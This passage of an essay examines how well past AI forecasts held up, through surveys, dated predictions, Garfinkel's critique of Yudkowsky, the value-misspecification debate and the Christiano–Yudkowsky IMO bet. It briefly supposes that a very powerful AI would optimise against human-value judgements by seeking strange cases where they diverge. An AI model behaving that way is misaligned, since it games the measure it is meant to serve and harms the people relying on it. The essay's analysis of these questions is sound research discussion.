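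Promised arguments probably don't explain this mistake. Goertzel's design was the best-known integrative one at the conference, and he didn't publish it in full until 2014, but other researchers had described integrative designs in print. Hardly anyone outside the conference expected large neural networks to do so well either. One participant did foresee part of what happened, saying that an AI might pass a third-grade exam through "advances in natural language processing" without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

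Answers varied widely on whether AGI would be dangerous. The survey asked for the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first AGI to pass the Turing test. Four of the 21 respondents put it above 60% in all three cases. Nobody can check the accuracy of these answers yet, and they matter most to the dispute over SIAI's Scary Idea.

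### Ninety-five dated predictions

Another approach is to collect past predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of SIAI searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) converted each of the 95 into a single median estimate.

Experts disagreed about when AI would arrive about as much as non-experts did. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for the experts' predictions and 27 for the non-experts'. Over a third of all predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after they were made, and the predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. The data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

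Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, explain why expertise helped so little. Experts do well at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on, but someone who predicts the arrival of AGI does so once and may wait decades for the answer. Armstrong and his coauthors also distinguish problems that yield to hard work from problems that need a new insight, whose solution dates are much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and they asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved. It was proved with AI in November 2026, which probably nobody in 2014 would have guessed.

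They concluded that predicted dates contain little useful information. Twelve years later some of the dates look better, but this doesn't show much skill. Kurzweil had long predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and anyone who said in 2008 that human-level AI was about 20 years away also has a fair chance of being roughly right. If people in every decade say that AI is 20 years away, the ones who say it 20 years before it arrives will be right, and they may have no better reasons than the people who said it in 1970.

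Two case studies in Armstrong and colleagues bear on whether publishing an argument makes its author more accurate. In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two others proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth on artificial intelligence. They thought that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. They were about as expert as anyone could be, broke the problem into parts, and put their plan in writing, but they badly underestimated how hard the problem was. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, published a combative paper comparing AI research to alchemy. He correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and gave good reasons, such as people's reliance on context to understand ambiguous sentences. But he went too far in suggesting that digital computers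 might be near their limits, since language models running on them now handle ambiguous sentences well.

Both sides had published their arguments, so publishing alone doesn't make people accurate. But publishing let Armstrong and colleagues work out which steps had failed.

Armstrong and colleagues also show why authors shouldn't grade their own work. They split Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who made 531 assessments. The volunteers judged 42% to be true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues found impressive because many predictions were quite specific. In two assessments that Kurzweil commissioned, he scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

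One argument in the paper is less convincing. Critics of the claim that badly programmed AIs would be dangerous kept proposing easy answers, and its defenders kept finding flaws in them. Armstrong and colleagues count this as evidence for the claim. That is fair when critics can read the whole argument. When they have had to piece it together themselves, as Goertzel and Karnofsky did, some of their failures may only show that they guessed wrong about what the argument was.

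### Garfinkel on deferring to Yudkowsky

In an April 2022 essay on LessWrong, Yudkowsky gave humanity almost no chance of surviving AI. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, noticed that many people were inclined to adopt Yudkowsky's estimates because he had thought about the subject for so long. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that they should give these estimates less weight, and listed some of Yudkowsky's earlier claims that Garfinkel considered overconfident.

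Two of Yudkowsky's forecasts had dates, and both failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, he expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, by 2010 at the latest, and probably to cause human extinction. In 2001 he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass people sometime between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010.

The third was the view Yudkowsky defended against Hanson in 2008, that a small project without huge computing power could suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world. Garfinkel thought progress since then had been more gradual and had needed far more computing power. Several very large companies were competing at the frontier in 2026, which fits Garfinkel's view, but Yudkowsky could say the leap hasn't happened yet.

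Garfinkel's fourth example is the most relevant to promised arguments. He said that Yudkowsky had treated the early case for AI risk as almost decisive although it still had crucial gaps. He stressed that Yudkowsky might have been right about the risk, but criticised him for being far more confident than the arguments justified *at the time*. Another example was Yudkowsky's reliance on coherence arguments, which say that an advanced AI will end up maximising some consistent goal because others could exploit it if it didn't. Armstrong and colleagues had already criticised Omohundro for a similar step. They pointed out that people are inconsistent too, but don't usually lose money to the same trick again and again.

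Some readers objected to Garfinkel's choice of examples. He had said that he was choosing examples of a particular kind of mistake and wasn't trying to give a balanced record. Such a list can show that Yudkowsky sometimes made very overconfident forecasts, but not how often. Six misses out of ten forecasts would be a much worse record than six out of a hundred. Readers also thought it unfair to count what Yudkowsky had written at 20 and later disowned. One commenter would have marked Hanson down much more for the 2008 debate, but thought both men had done far better than most people just by seeing so early that AI would matter.

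Others objected that Garfinkel was treating an open question as settled. The same commenter said that researchers were far from agreeing that AI progress would stay gradual, so it was wrong to list Yudkowsky's view next to two predictions that had plainly failed. This objection seems right. Garfinkel had two clear misses, both from more than 20 years earlier, but whether his other examples count as misses depends on what one already believes about AI.

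A third group accepted that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought readers should correct his numbers and keep paying attention to his ideas. One of them asked readers to suppose that his probabilities for his biggest claims were twice what they should be. A claim he put at 90% would then deserve 45%. That would be a terrible record for a forecaster, but 45% is still an enormous chance of something most people hadn't considered. In the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 2%. Someone replied that Garfinkel had asked only whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve unusual weight, which is a separate question from whether he is an unusually original thinker.

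Garfinkel later posted reflections on the discussion, writing that in a second version he would either drop the overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. He needed to weigh the bad forecasts against the reasons for trusting Yudkowsky, rather than only list them.

### What had MIRI predicted about human values?

At least Garfinkel's first two examples were clear enough to score. Sometimes people can't even agree on what somebody predicted.

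By 2023, GPT-4 could follow instructions sensibly and tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour about as well as most people. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) asked whether Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should therefore conclude that this part of the alignment problem was easier than they had thought. Barnett later co-wrote one of the critiques of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

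The dispute goes back to texts like Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which describes a machine that can bring about any outcome its user specifies. You ask it to get your mother out of a burning building, and the building explodes, throwing her clear but killing her. You could add that she must be alive, but then she might end up badly injured, and so on. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality.

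Barnett read MIRI as having said that it would be very hard to give a computer a function that judges outcomes roughly as ordinary people do. GPT-4 comes close to being such a function. If you describe the exploding building to it and ask whether this is a good way to rescue someone, its answer will be no. Programmers could in principle use judgements like that to specify what another AI should aim for. Barnett noted at the top of his post that he was *not* accusing MIRI of having thought that AIs wouldn't understand human values.

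MIRI's researchers answered that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about human values, and that GPT-4's understanding of those values is little evidence of what a more powerful AI would want. They could point to Bensinger's 2013 post on the difference between understanding values and caring about them, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. Yudkowsky also added a note to his 2007 essay, saying that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the wishing machine wasn't an AI, and that the essay was about how much information it takes to specify human values, an amount that doesn't shrink when a machine learns them.

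The older texts, including Yudkowsky's 2006 reply to Hibbard about smiley faces, clearly support MIRI on the question of understanding. But they don't refute Barnett, who asked whether people could get a usable description of human values *before* anyone built a superintelligent AI. One reader of his post recalled that around 2007 people like them thought this was impossible, because only a superintelligence could supply the description and it would kill everyone first. If MIRI held that view too, GPT-4 contradicted its expectations.

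Another reader thought the old problem would come back in a different form. GPT-4's judgements may match ours in ordinary cases, but a very powerful AI trying to score as highly as possible by those judgements would search for strange cases where they differ from ours. So a superintelligence may need a better description of human values than a chatbot does.

Both sides could probably have avoided most of this argument if someone at MIRI had written down a forecast in 2007, such as a 10% chance that by 2025 a program would agree with most people about 95 out of 100 everyday moral questions. Instead, readers have to infer a prediction from the essay's story about a wishing machine. The essay was published in full and gave an argument that people could criticise, so it was not a promissory argument, but it didn't say what its author expected to see along the way.

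### A forecast with odds

In November 2021, Yudkowsky did agree to a forecast with numbers. He and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had been debating whether AI progress would be smooth, as Christiano expected, or come in jumps. They looked for an upcoming event they disagreed about and found the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the world's best school students try to solve six very hard problems.

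*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of a bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest would do well enough in it to earn a gold medal. Yudkowsky said his probability was "at least 16%", and he would have to look into it before saying how much higher. The forecasting site Metaculus gave about 8% at the time, with a median date of 2039.

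Christiano also put a 4% chance on an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests. To avoid later arguments about which problem was hardest, he defined it in advance as problem 6, with two exceptions. Problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

In July 2025, a model from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold, so Yudkowsky had the better forecast. But neither model solved problem 6, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance didn't happen that year. The year before, Google DeepMind's systems had solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. That problem was algebra, though, and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under the rule problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the systems hadn't solved it. Without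 the rule, people could easily have argued that Christiano had lost that forecast too.

Even this forecast had an ambiguous deadline. On the Manifold betting page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that he and Yudkowsky had at different times said "end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO". The difference turned out not to matter because the models won gold at the contest itself.

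Yudkowsky gave a 16% probability to an AI winning gold, twice Christiano's 8%. Because an AI did win, someone who had trusted both men equally should now favour Yudkowsky's way of forecasting by 2 to 1. Christiano had agreed beforehand that this result would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained much less, because his 92% for that outcome is only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

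Odds of 2 to 1 are weak evidence, and both men had thought that gold was unlikely. If events like this happen 16% of the time, most questions would come out in Christiano's favour, and each would slightly offset Yudkowsky's gains from his occasional wins. A reader would need nearly 90 independent questions, on average, before the odds reached 20 to 1 that 16% was a better forecast than 8%. The result is also weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. Christiano had written that an early gold would perhaps raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That is a large change, but it concerns when powerful AI will arrive, not what goals it will have.

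Still, readers could score Yudkowsky's forecast without knowing why he had made it. Someone who can't publish an argument, or doesn't have time to, can publish a probability and a date. Doing so takes a minute, and over the years it gives readers some way to judge the author's unpublished reasons.

### Other reasons for being wrong

The AGI writers would probably have made many mistakes even if they had published everything promptly. Nobody had built an AGI, so they had no data on how one behaves. Their forecasts were about events decades away, and most of them never got results in time to learn from them. The field was also tiny. A few dozen people who read the same books and argue on the same mailing lists are likely to make the same mistakes, and one influential person's error can spread to most of them.

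None of these studies isolates the effect of unpublished arguments. Participants in the AGI-09 survey weren't asked which arguments they had relied on or whether they had read them. Armstrong and Sotala compared experts with non-experts, but not people who had published their reasoning with people who had only promised to. Their 95 predictions could be sorted that way, but there are too few. With about 47 in each group and a standard deviation of 26 years, the spread of dates would have to differ by about eight years to stand out from chance. The comparison also wouldn't be fair, because people who finish their papers may be more careful forecasters anyway. Most of the works on Muehlhauser's 2012 list did appear, but that only shows that their authors were reliable at finishing papers.

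A few cases suggest the habit did some harm. If SIAI had published its argument, the readers who thought SIAI had "proved" that OpenCog would kill everyone could have seen how far the argument was from a proof. If Yudkowsky had tried to write up the mathematics of stable goals well before 2013, he might have learned sooner how hard it was, though he may have needed those years to see the difficulty.

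There is decent evidence that some mistakes lasted longer because arguments went unpublished, but no good evidence about whether the habit made the field less accurate overall. It may have mattered less than the lack of dates and probabilities, which made mistakes hard to notice, even for the people who made them.

AI companies have started to ask for written arguments before they use or release a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases, structured arguments from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as a goal, and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release, but outsiders can look for flaws only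 in the safety cases OpenAI publishes.
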